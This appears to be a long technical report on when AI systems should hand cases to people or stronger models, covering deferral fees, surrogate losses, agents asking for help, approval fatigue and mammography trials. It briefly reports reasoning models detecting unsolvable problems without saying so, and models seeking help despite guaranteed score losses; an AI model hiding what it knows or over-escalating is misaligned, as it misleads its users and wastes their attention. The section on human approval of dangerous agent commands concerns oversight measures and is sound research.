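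Suppose the model has a 0.30 chance of error on a case and a person has a 0.22 chance. The trigger should hand the case over if the fee for deferring is below 0.08, the difference between the two. With no fee, the expected loss from deferring is 0.22, so the person should take the case, but a fee of 0.10 raises that loss to 0.32, so the model should keep it.

The fee and both losses have to be in the same units, which is easy to get wrong. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the loss that counts errors for the person but uses cross-entropy for the model, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. If there are two possible answers and the model rightly gives one of them a 70% chance, its expected error is 0.30 but its expected cross-entropy is 0.61. Minimising this loss would hand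 the case to the person at any fee below 0.39, nearly five times the correct limit of 0.08.

The mismatch can also prevent deferral altogether. Mozannar and Sontag extended the loss to more than two classes and tested it on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the trigger learned never to defer.

### What a surrogate loss does

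The switch s makes the loss hard to minimise directly. A small change to the trigger usually changes no decisions, so the loss stays the same until a case crosses the threshold, and then it jumps. Neural networks learn by following the slope of the loss, which here is zero almost everywhere. Madras and colleagues avoided this problem by having the trigger output a probability of deferring during training.

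Mozannar and Sontag use a surrogate loss instead, which is a smooth function that is easier to minimise. They prove that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that its exact minimum gives the same decisions as the original loss. The surrogate treats "defer" as one more class, so a ten-class classifier has eleven outputs, which add up to 1. For each training case, the loss is

**−log(output for the correct class) − r × log(output for "defer"),**

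where r is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains and the network learns the correct class in the usual way. When the expert was right, raising either output reduces the loss.

At the exact minimum, the output for each class is the probability of that class divided by 1 + q, where q is the expert's chance of being right. The output for "defer" is q ÷ (1 + q). In the example above, the model's best answer has a 0.70 chance of being right and the person has a 0.78 chance. The output is 0.39 for the model's best answer and 0.44 for "defer", so the system defers, which is correct when the fee is zero.

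### Experiments that charge nothing

Mozannar and Sontag note that a fee for deferring could be added to the expert's loss, but their CIFAR-10 experiments penalize only errors. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* also penalizes only errors, for simplicity. Assuming that the expert is free is reasonable when testing whether a loss works, but it can change which method looks best.

The table below compares the three systems from the earlier results with crowd workers' labels. It gives each system's total cost, in errors per 1,000 images, at three fees, calculated from the published accuracy and coverage.

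| Training method | No fee | Fee of 0.04 | Fee of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, with estimated expert labels | 37 | 56 | 85 |
| Joint training in two steps | 40 | 55 | 79 |
| Separate confidence estimates | 49 | 57 | 70 |

At a deferral fee of 0.10, the method with the fewest errors has the highest cost because it defers 483 images, while the method with the lowest cost defers 205. At 0.04, the differences are too small to separate the methods. Training included no fee, so each method might do better if it were trained with the fee used in evaluation.

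Mao ran the same experiments with two definitions of the cost of consulting an expert. The experts were other neural networks of different sizes. In the first version, the cost was 1 if the expert was wrong and 0 if it was right. The second added a base cost for each expert, which was higher for larger networks. The table shows the whole system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

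| Dataset and cost of an expert | One expert | Two experts | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, errors only | 73.3% | 77.1% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-10, errors plus base cost | 73.7% | 76.3% | 76.4% |
| SVHN, errors only | 92.1% | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| SVHN, errors plus base cost | 92.4% | 93.2% | 93.4% |

On CIFAR-10, going from one expert to three raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points when training included no base cost and by 2.7 points when it did. The third expert accounted for 1.6 points of the gain without a base cost, but only 0.1 points with it. Systems trained with a base cost probably defer to the larger experts less often. Mao's results tables give accuracy but not deferral rates or total cost, so we can't tell from them whether this explanation is right or whether the extra accuracy justified the added cost.

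### When a fee damages the classifier

Adding a deferral fee to the loss can cause the opposite problem. In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) studied two popular surrogate losses designed mainly for deferral without a fee. With a fee, both made the classifier underfit, performing badly even on its training data.

In the form of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate that the team analysed, a fee of c adds this term to the loss:

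**c × sum over all classes of −log(output for that class).**

The term becomes large when the output for any class approaches zero, so training pushes the network to give some probability to every class, including the wrong ones. Suppose there are K classes, the correct class is certain and the expert is wrong. At the exact minimum, the output for the correct class exceeds the output for each other class by only 1 ÷ (1 + Kc), where c is the fee. If c is 0.10, this gap is 0.50 for ten classes, 0.09 for 100 and 0.01 for 1,000.

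The correct class still has the highest output at the exact minimum of the loss, so the loss is consistent. But a network trained on a limited number of cases only gets near that minimum. When the gap is 0.01, a small estimation error is enough to give a wrong class the highest output.

Narasimhan and colleagues showed the problem on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, using a small network as the classifier and a larger one as the expert. As they raised the fee for deferring from 0 towards 1, the small network's accuracy on its training images fell considerably. Mozannar and Sontag's original version is less vulnerable because it underfits only on cases that the expert gets wrong.

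High fees weaken the classifier when the system depends on it most, because a system with a high fee should keep most cases. At high fees, the systems trained with these losses did much worse than the same small network trained normally, without deferral. A weakened classifier also makes deferral look more useful than it is. If the fee raises the model's error on some cases from 20% to 30%, a person who errs on 22% of them appears to improve the result by eight points, although a properly trained model would have done better than the person.

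### Fitting the trigger after the model

The remedy proposed by Narasimhan and colleagues is to keep the fee out of the classifier's training. They offer two ways to do this:

- Threshold correction trains a network with no fee to estimate the probability of each class and the expert's chance of error. The system then defers when the model's estimated chance of error is at least the expert's plus the fee. Developers can change the fee at any time without retraining.
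- Post-hoc training freezes the classifier and trains only the trigger, with the fee included. It needs a new training run for each fee, but it can work when the probability estimates are poor.

The team tested both methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The experts were networks trained on only some of the classes, such as the dogs in ImageNet. Both methods were more accurate than the existing losses at most deferral rates, and the gains were clearest when the system deferred few cases. Threshold correction did slightly better than post-hoc training, but post-hoc training did better on a synthetic problem where the classifier was too simple to estimate probabilities well.

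A trigger based only on the model's confidence did badly when it sent many images to these specialists, because they were little better than guessing outside their own classes and the trigger didn't take that into account. When the expert had been trained on every class, the confidence trigger was almost as good as the new methods. Estimating the fallback's errors therefore matters most when the fallback is good at some cases and bad at others. All the experts in these image tests were networks, so the results don't show how well either new method would estimate the errors of a radiologist or a moderator.

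Mao found a similar advantage in experiments on abstention, which measured errors on kept cases plus a fixed penalty for each abstention. Compared with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, training the classifier first and the trigger second reduced this total from 4.48% to 3.31% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.40% to 9.23% on CIFAR-100.

There is still a good argument for training the classifier and the trigger together. Mozannar and Sontag describe data with two groups, where the expert is perfect on the larger group and the classifier can only draw a straight line between classes. Training the classifier first would produce a compromise between the groups that might fit neither. Joint training can fit the classifier to the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. In 200 simulated trials of this kind, joint training beat separately trained confidence estimates by an average of 6.4 percentage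 points.

Leitão and colleagues point out that this specialisation makes the system fragile. If a bank's fraud analysts are unavailable, the model has to decide cases it never learned to handle. It also can't give the analysts a useful score for the cases it defers. A bank could measure this risk before launch by scoring the model on the cases it defers as well as those it keeps. For a large network with plenty of data, specialisation probably gains less, so the extra robustness of separate training is likely to be worth more.

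### Paying to learn about the fallback

A trigger can't account for the fallback's errors until someone has paid the fallback to decide training cases. Leitão and colleagues point out that a bank can't simply reuse its analysts' past decisions, because a deployed system sends them only the difficult cases.

In the 1,000-case example at the start of the report, deferral saved $800 compared with the model alone, before any standing cost. Buying human decisions for 10,000 training cases at $5 each would cost $50,000, and at that rate the system would have to process 62,500 cases to earn it back.

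*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* gives an algorithm for buying fewer decisions when there are several experts. The correct answers to the training cases are already known, so the only question is which experts to consult. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules for assigning cases and goes through the training cases one at a time:

1. It picks one expert at random.
2. It works out how much the candidate rules disagree about sending this case to that expert, and uses the largest disagreement as the probability of buying the expert's decision.
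3. If it buys the decision, it gives the result extra weight to make up for the similar decisions it didn't buy.
4. It drops any candidate whose estimated loss is clearly worse than the best one's.

For example, if there are four experts and the algorithm has a 50% chance of requesting a decision, it requests a given expert's decision one time in eight, so each requested decision counts eight times. When the candidates agree, a decision would not help choose between them, so the algorithm rarely requests one.

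The standard approach consults every expert on every case, while the budgeted algorithm consults at most one per case. The budgeted algorithm matched the standard approach's accuracy with less than 40% of the queries, which would reduce the $50,000 in the example to below $20,000. If one of the candidate rules is perfect, the expected number of queries grows roughly with the square root of the number of training cases, so 100 times as many cases require about ten times as many queries.

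That guarantee assumes that every case has at least one option with zero loss. The assumption is plausible when only errors count and there are many experts. If every outside expert has a fee, the assumption fails whenever the free model is wrong. The algorithm reduces only the cost of training, so a system trained this way can still defer too often in use if its loss includes no fee.

### Buying an answer without adopting it

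A system can also learn about its experts while it is in use. Montreuil and colleagues study this for numerical predictions, where the system may correct an expert's answer before using it. In each round, the system has its own prediction and a list of available experts with their fees. It can use its own prediction for free, or it can pay an expert's fee and correct the answer with a rule it fixed before receiving it. The system learns the true outcome at the end of every round, and its loss is the squared error plus any fee.

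Suppose the weather model described earlier has a constant upward bias of two degrees, with a mean squared error of 5 before correction and 1 after it. The system's own forecast has an error of 4, and consulting the weather model adds a fee of 1. The total loss from consulting it is 6 without the correction, which is worse than the system's own forecast, and 2 with the correction, which is better. A system that hasn't yet learned the correction will incur a loss of about 6 on each of its first few consultations and may stop consulting the model. It then never collects the data that would have shown the weather model to be the better choice.

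The team's algorithm, Response-Aware UCB, allows for this. It learns one correction from each expert's own record and another from all the experts' records, then mixes the two according to how well each has worked for that expert. It starts new experts with the shared correction. It also calculates how much of the experts' past losses could be due to unfinished corrections, and keeps buying from an expert whose corrected answers might still be worth the fee.

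Montreuil and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the total extra cost compared with the best possible choices grows no faster than √T × log(T + 1) over T rounds. The resulting bound on the average extra cost per round falls by a factor of about five between round 100 and round 10,000. On four streams of test data, the algorithm had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged.

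These results depend on learning the true outcome every time, whoever made the prediction. That is realistic for the weather but not for loan applications that a bank refuses. The theory also assumes that requesting an answer doesn't affect the outcome, so it would not cover a driver who takes over and changes what happens next on the road.

### Can one fee cover time, workload and risk?

A single fee works well if every handoff costs about the same, as when one computer program calls another at a set price. Human handoffs vary much more in time and risk. Some of this variation is predictable from the case, such as a difficult image or dense traffic, and the fee can include it. Montreuil and colleagues allow a different fee for each expert and each case, provided the system knows the fee before deciding.

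Workload is harder to include because it depends on the other cases in the queue. Leitão and colleagues criticise learning to defer for choosing the best decision-maker for each case separately, as if people had unlimited time.

A fee can still ration people's time if it changes with their capacity. Suppose a team can review 50 of the next 1,000 cases. The system can rank the cases by how much human review is expected to reduce the chance of error, and set the fee so that it defers only the top 50. If two reviewers call in sick and the team can handle only 30, the system can raise the fee until it defers only 30. The main practical reason to set the threshold after training is that nobody can retrain a classifier every time staffing changes.

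The choice of score matters when moving the threshold. In their chest X-ray experiments, Mozannar and Sontag trained a system once and then varied the share of cases it deferred. They ranked cases by the gap between the network's raw score for "defer" and its raw score for the highest-scoring class. At the exact minimum of their surrogate, that gap depends on the ratio between the expert's and the model's chances of being right, but when deferral carries a fee, the correct decision depends on the difference between those chances.

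For example, an expert might have a 95% chance of being right on one X-ray where the model has 85%, and a 68% chance on another where the model has 60%. Deferring gains ten points on the first and eight on the second, so at a fee of 0.09 only the first is worth deferring. Ranking by the ratio of the expert's chance to the model's would put the second X-ray ahead. Threshold correction avoids this by comparing the estimated probabilities directly.

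Those estimates must also stay accurate after the threshold moves. If the fee falls, a reviewer will get more cases and may tire. The developer can then remeasure the reviewer's errors at the new workload and update the estimate without retraining the classifier.

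## How should an AI agent's requests for help be scored?

An AI agent works through a task in a series of actions, such as running searches, editing files or moving a robot arm, and it can ask for help before any of them. The deferral rule then has to compare how the whole task would turn out, not only the next answer. At each step, the agent should

**ask when V_ask(s) − V_continue(s) > h,**

where s is the current situation, V_ask is the expected value of the final result if the agent gets help now, V_continue is the expected value if it carries on for the moment, and h is the handover cost.

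An evaluator has to score the whole run and subtract everything spent on help, because the value of a request depends on what happens before and after it. The agent's earlier actions helped to create s. If a travel-booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket and then asks which week the customer wanted, even a perfect answer can't recover the fare. V_continue includes the option of asking later, when the agent may know better what to ask. If the helper hands control back, the agent can get into trouble again.

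### Robots that ask for help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, trained robots to pass control to a person when a situation was unfamiliar or the estimated risk of failure was high. They defined the person's burden as

**burden = number of handovers × (switching delay + human actions per handover).**

The robot takes control back when its planned action is close to the person's and the risk is low. The risk must be lower for the robot to take control back than to keep it, which prevents rapid switching.

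In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, ThriftyDAgger used 0.88 handovers and 43.6 human actions per training episode, while an earlier method used 3.89 handovers and 19.8 actions. By the formula above, ThriftyDAgger's burden is lower only if each switch takes longer than about eight human actions. These averages exclude failed episodes and the help people gave in them.

Hoque and colleagues also measured how interruptions affected people's other work. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the participants found 33 pairs of cards. With the best earlier method that let people play the game, the averages were 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs.

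Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a language model to propose next actions, such as putting the plastic bowl or the metal bowl in the microwave. A threshold fitted to 400 example scenarios removed the unlikely actions, and if more than one remained, the robot asked a person to choose. The team measured help by the number of options shown and by the share of steps or trials in which the robot asked. When a real robot arm sorted toy food, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked at 58% of steps but in 92% of trials, so someone had to be available for almost every trial. The method guarantees a chosen success rate only if that person always answers correctly.

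### A price for each step of help

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. A novice program faces tasks unlike those it trained on, and at every step a trigger gives control to either the novice or an expert, which is another program. The trigger has no access to the expert during training.

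Each step of help reduces net reward by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points over 100 steps and α is 0.4, the penalty is 0.04 points for one step of help and 1.2 points for 30 steps. At α = 1, an agent that hands over the whole task earns a net reward of about zero. The main score is the area under the curve of net reward as α goes from 0 to 1, which gives every value of α equal weight.

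None of the 23 methods came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more elaborate triggers in several environments. Danesh and colleagues attribute these results to the narrow range of rules that existing methods consider, because triggers trained directly on the test conditions did much better in ten environments.

The penalty for handovers doesn't count switching, so ten separate one-step handovers are penalized the same as one lasting ten steps. That may be fair when the expert is a program, but a person would have to work out the situation anew at each handover. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real costs vary with time and context.

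### Finding the missing information

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether language-model agents notice that they need to ask for help. The team took 300 programming and database tasks and, in each, removed three to five essential details or made them unclear. One database task, for example, involves counting "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Agents can put questions to a separate language model, which returns the stored correct answer if the question is about one of these details and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

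The table shows the share of tasks that agents passed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Ask-F1 | Programming, full information | Programming, must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
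| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

Questions have no explicit price. Ask-F1 instead combines the share of questions that were relevant with the share of gaps that the agent resolved. If each relevant question resolves a different gap, then

**Ask-F1 = 2 × gaps resolved ÷ (questions asked + gaps in the task).**

An agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions scores 8 ÷ 55, or 14.5%. Under this formula, one more question raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a gap is more than half the current score. An agent scoring 58% therefore gains from asking only if that chance is above 29%, while an agent scoring 22% gains if it is above 11%, although the question takes the same amount of the user's time. The score also doesn't reflect how serious a wrong result would be. On the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 but passed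 the most tasks.

The team kept only tasks that its reference models passed at most 5% of the time without help. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents find missing details, but not how often ordinary work requires a question. Agents also couldn't ask about everything at the start. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it saw only the task description.

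Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under this scoring alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. Training improved both the model's questions and its pass rate on new tasks.

### When the answer comes too late

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a task. They gave agents the missing information at fixed points, set as percentages of the number of actions a fully informed agent would take. The agents couldn't ask for it, and the information was free and always correct. The figures below again count success in at least one of three attempts.

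| Task and missing information | Never told | Told at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% |
| Tool use, input data | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% |
| Code repair, input data | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal near the start raised success by 38 percentage points, but learning it halfway through raised it by only four. If asking a question were as bad as a ten-point drop in success, an agent should ask at the start but not halfway through. In code repair, learning the goal 90% of the way through still added 25 points, which clearly contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Each row is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so the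 small rises and falls mean little.

In a separate test, the agents could decide for themselves to ask for help during 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. A score that recorded only whether the agent asked would give these late questions full credit.

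### Charging for the user's attention

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, score each question by how much of the user's attention it takes. They tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, with GPT-5.5 playing a user who makes a vague request and gives details only when asked. Each question counts as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is avoidable, for instance because the user has already answered it. Another language model sets the two additions. When two annotators compared pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions, they found the one with the higher total more tiring in 75% of the pairs they didn't call a tie.

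Limiting agents to between one and three questions reduced the attention they required from users by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the reward. Most of that reward did not depend on asking, since agents that asked nothing already earned about 72% of the reward. A limit of one question kept only 49% of the gain from asking, and a limit of three kept 80%. Questions beyond the third added 1.8 points of reward, on a 100-point scale, for each unit of attention, so they are worth asking only if the user values a unit of attention at less than 1.8 points.

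Some models gain far more from each question than others. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points over not asking, or about 1 point per question. GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions per task and gained 31.9 points, or about 20 points per question.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each planned question against a record of what the user had already told them. This cut the attention cost by another 13% with little loss of reward. It also added an average of 1.8 model calls and about 15,000 tokens per session, which the attention cost doesn't include.

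### Do agents respond to the price?

Penalizing an agent's questions improves its decisions only if the agent takes the penalty into account. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that models have very different thresholds for escalating a decision, even within one family, with GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differing by 38 percentage points. Stating the penalties and letting the models reason for longer brought their decisions close to the best possible, although the tests covered only binary predictions with known, fixed penalties.

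By contrast, *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that seven models asked an expert for help more often, by 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points, after researchers introduced a penalty for asking. The models had been told what score to expect from consulting the expert, and some kept asking even when doing so was certain to lose points. Before relying on a penalty to control an agent, a developer should check that raising it makes requests less frequent.

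### Simulated users who always know the answer

Testing an agent with a helper who is always right measures the most that asking could achieve. Suppose a correct answer raises the agent's chance of success from 40% to 78%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 20%. If the user is right 80% of the time, the chance of success after asking is about 66%, so asking adds about 26 points instead of 38.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities. About 9% of the users' answers conflicted with the task. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others, though part of that gap may come from agents asking more questions on hard tasks. Of the agents' 609 questions, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. Within the same task,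 runs in which the agent asked a question scored higher than runs without one for four models and lower for five.

Asking can also seem more useful than it is when a simulated user volunteers nothing, because a real customer might mention the missing detail anyway. Zhang and colleagues found that, with a limit of one question, the question check raised GPT-6-Astra's reward by 11.7 points when users gave only the details the model asked for. The same check lowered the reward by 2.5 points with the benchmarks' original users, who volunteered more.

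Simulated users can make agents look worse or better than they are. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout. According to the summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers understated its performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Even a realistic conversation may not be enough to make the score accurate. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that an automatic score can disagree with real users about whether the agent completed the task.

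### Declining without a fallback

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, including questions with no known answer, a false premise or missing details. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) suggests that reasoning models often detect that a problem has no solution but don't report it.

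These tests score whether the model declines, not whether anyone then answers the question. That is enough for a question with no known answer, since no fallback could do better. But if someone asks for a safe dose without naming the drug, a model that just declines leaves them without an answer they could easily have had. An evaluation should give more credit for asking which drug they mean than for declining, and then check the answer they eventually get.

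### When the helper is a stronger model

In a cascade, a cheap model handles most cases and escalates the rest to a stronger, more expensive one. Developers can read the cost and delay from their logs, but they also need to know how well the stronger model does on those cases.

Suppose a small model gets 80 of 100 cases right and escalates 25, including 15 of its 20 errors. The large model gets 92 of the 100 right. If it is also 92% accurate on the escalated cases, it makes two errors there, and the cascade makes seven, one fewer than the large model alone. But if all eight of the large model's errors are among the escalated cases, the cascade makes 13. At one cent per small-model call and ten cents per large-model call, the cascade costs 3.5 cents a case either way, so the difference in accuracy doesn't show up in the cost.

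There is some evidence that models fail on the same tasks. Gulati and colleagues ranked tasks by how often each model succeeded, then compared the rankings on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). On simulated office work, models from three companies had correlations of 0.78 to 0.87. Across all the benchmarks and four models, the correlations were 0.34 to 0.67. HiL-Bench is an extreme case because only the helper can provide the facts missing from its tasks. A stronger model would mostly fail on them too, so the agent should ask the user instead.

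*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) works out when a weaker agent should escalate to a stronger one partway through a task. The weaker agent keeps updating its estimate of its own chance of success, and escalates when the estimate falls below a threshold that changes over time. The paper proves a limit on the extra cost from errors in this estimate, and concludes that improving the estimate matters more than refining the decision rule. But even a perfect estimate of the weaker agent's chances wouldn't show whether the stronger one would succeed. An evaluator should also count the cost of the stronger agent reading the work done so far.

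### How often agents stop in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. As tasks became more complex, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often, and more often than users interrupted it. It asked over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%. Anthropic cautions that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

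Users' interruptions can help reveal questions the agent failed to ask. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and the agent could probably have asked for some of that information.

The number of interruptions is a poor measure of the agent's judgment because it depends on how people supervise. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also twice as likely to let the agent act without approving each step. People who approve every action have less need to interrupt, so the rate can rise when they stop doing so, even if the agent hasn't become worse at asking.

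### Approval fatigue

A trigger that requests approval for every action can tire the person who reviews the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading the requests.

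A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who got through that many requests may have been less careful from the start, so fatigue might not explain the whole drop. All the testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not have damaged their own projects.

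If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read, a user who catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones spends about ten hours reading for every dangerous command stopped. At a 5% catch rate, that rises to nearly 28 hours. A benchmark with a simulated user who never tires would not measure this reading time.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approval requests with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. A fair comparison also needs the share of safe commands that the testers and the classifier each blocked, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every dangerous one. The results do show that the testers would have added little as a fallback for the classifier. They rejected about 15% of the dangerous commands that it blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed. To catch those six, people would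 have had to read every command that the classifier let through, including the safe ones.

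## What do trials and rollouts of whole systems show?

A hospital can test a trigger without estimating each of its downsides separately. It can send some patients through the usual pathway and others through one with the trigger, then compare their outcomes. If the trigger leaves radiologists with a more tiring list of cases, or sends a review panel more cases than it can review carefully, the extra mistakes will affect the results even if nobody thought to look for them. Separate accuracy scores for the model and the radiologists would not reflect these mistakes.

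The comparison covers only the outcomes the hospital records, so a trial that counts cancers but not working hours can't show whether the trigger saves money. It also measures the pathway as a whole. If a pathway with AI finds more cancers, the reason might be the trigger, the AI's marks on the images, or the extra time radiologists have for each exam. Trials are slow and expensive, so researchers often start by simulating the new pathway with old records.

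### Simulating a pathway with old readings

The Dutch screening study by Verboom and colleagues, discussed earlier, is a simulation of this kind. It used 41,469 exams from 15,522 women, according to RSNA, with thresholds set on half of the women and tested on the other half. The AI decided the 38% of exams it was confident about. The combined pathway found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 and 23.9 for two radiologists. In a test half of about 20,700 exams, that is roughly two fewer cancers found and four fewer recalls.

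Two radiologists had already read every exam at the time of screening, between 2003 and 2018. The researchers reused those decisions for the 62% of exams that the AI would have handed over, so no radiologist read a list of deferred exams for this study. In Dutch double reading, two radiologists assess the mammogram independently, and if they disagree about a recall, one of them looks again and may ask a third radiologist to decide (Gommers, 2026, *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*).

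The old decisions used in the simulation do reflect how hard the deferred exams were, because they include the radiologists' mistakes. Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, quotes Verboom as saying that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was unsure about.

It also assumes that radiologists would make the same decision on each exam if the AI had removed the exams it was confident about. The share of women with cancer would hardly change, since it was 8.6 per 1,000 among the uncertain exams and about 9.1 per 1,000 overall. The prevalence effect is therefore less of a concern here than with a trigger that removes only healthy women. But the remaining exams would include more dense breasts, which are harder to read, and fewer easy exams between the difficult ones. In the laboratory experiment in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening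 related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a set of exams, half of which came from women with cancer, and flagged 59% of the set. Other radiologists had flagged only 34% of the same exams during ordinary screening.

Old records also contain no reading times for the exams that would be left to radiologists. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* points out that reading 38% fewer exams may not cut reading time by 38%, particularly if the remaining exams take longer. The records can't show how women would react either. In the simulated pathway, the AI alone would make 19% of the recall decisions, and Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. If some of them stopped attending, the programme would find fewer cancers.

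### An earlier simulation and its use in practice

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had simulated a similar pathway with German records. The AI clears exams it classifies as normal with high confidence and marks those it classifies as suspicious with high confidence, which the team calls a safety net. A radiologist decides the rest. The team tested this on 2,793 exams with cancer and 80,058 normal ones from two screening sites that had not supplied training data, and weighted the results to match the real proportions.

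The AI alone was worse than a single radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity of 91.3% against 93.4%. The AI and radiologist together beat the radiologist alone by 2.6 percentage points on sensitivity and 1.0 on specificity, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of exams without a human reading them.

This simulation also reused the radiologists' original decisions and assumed that they would accept every confident classification by the AI. Leibig and colleagues say that this let them avoid modelling how people and the AI would interact. But a radiologist can dismiss a safety-net warning, and each dismissal of a real cancer would reduce the gain. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so a cancer that both original readers missed could not count against them, and the AI could get no credit for spotting it. Vara, a company that develops screening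 software, funded the study and employed most of its authors.

German screening centres later used the same two-part design with real patients, though radiologists still read the exams that the AI tagged as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these exams and 67 seconds on each other exam. The AI tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, so not having radiologists read those would save about 43% of their reading time. The tag may have made radiologists read faster, in which case the saving compared with reading without AI would be larger. Safety-net exams took the longest, with a median of 99 seconds.

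The German team also calculated that if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal, the pathway would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group and recalled 15% fewer women. This is more convincing than a simulation based only on old records, because the radiologists who read the remaining exams were working with the AI. But they also read the exams tagged as normal, and the rollout was not randomised, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

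### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national screening programme. Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the standard group, two radiologists read each exam. In the AI group, the system gave each exam a risk score. One radiologist read the exams with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

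In MASAI, the AI never decided a case alone. Its trigger determined whether a second person would read the exam, so MASAI was more a test of rationing human effort than of full deferral. The trigger reduced the number of readings by 44%, which implies that nearly nine in ten exams had only one reader.

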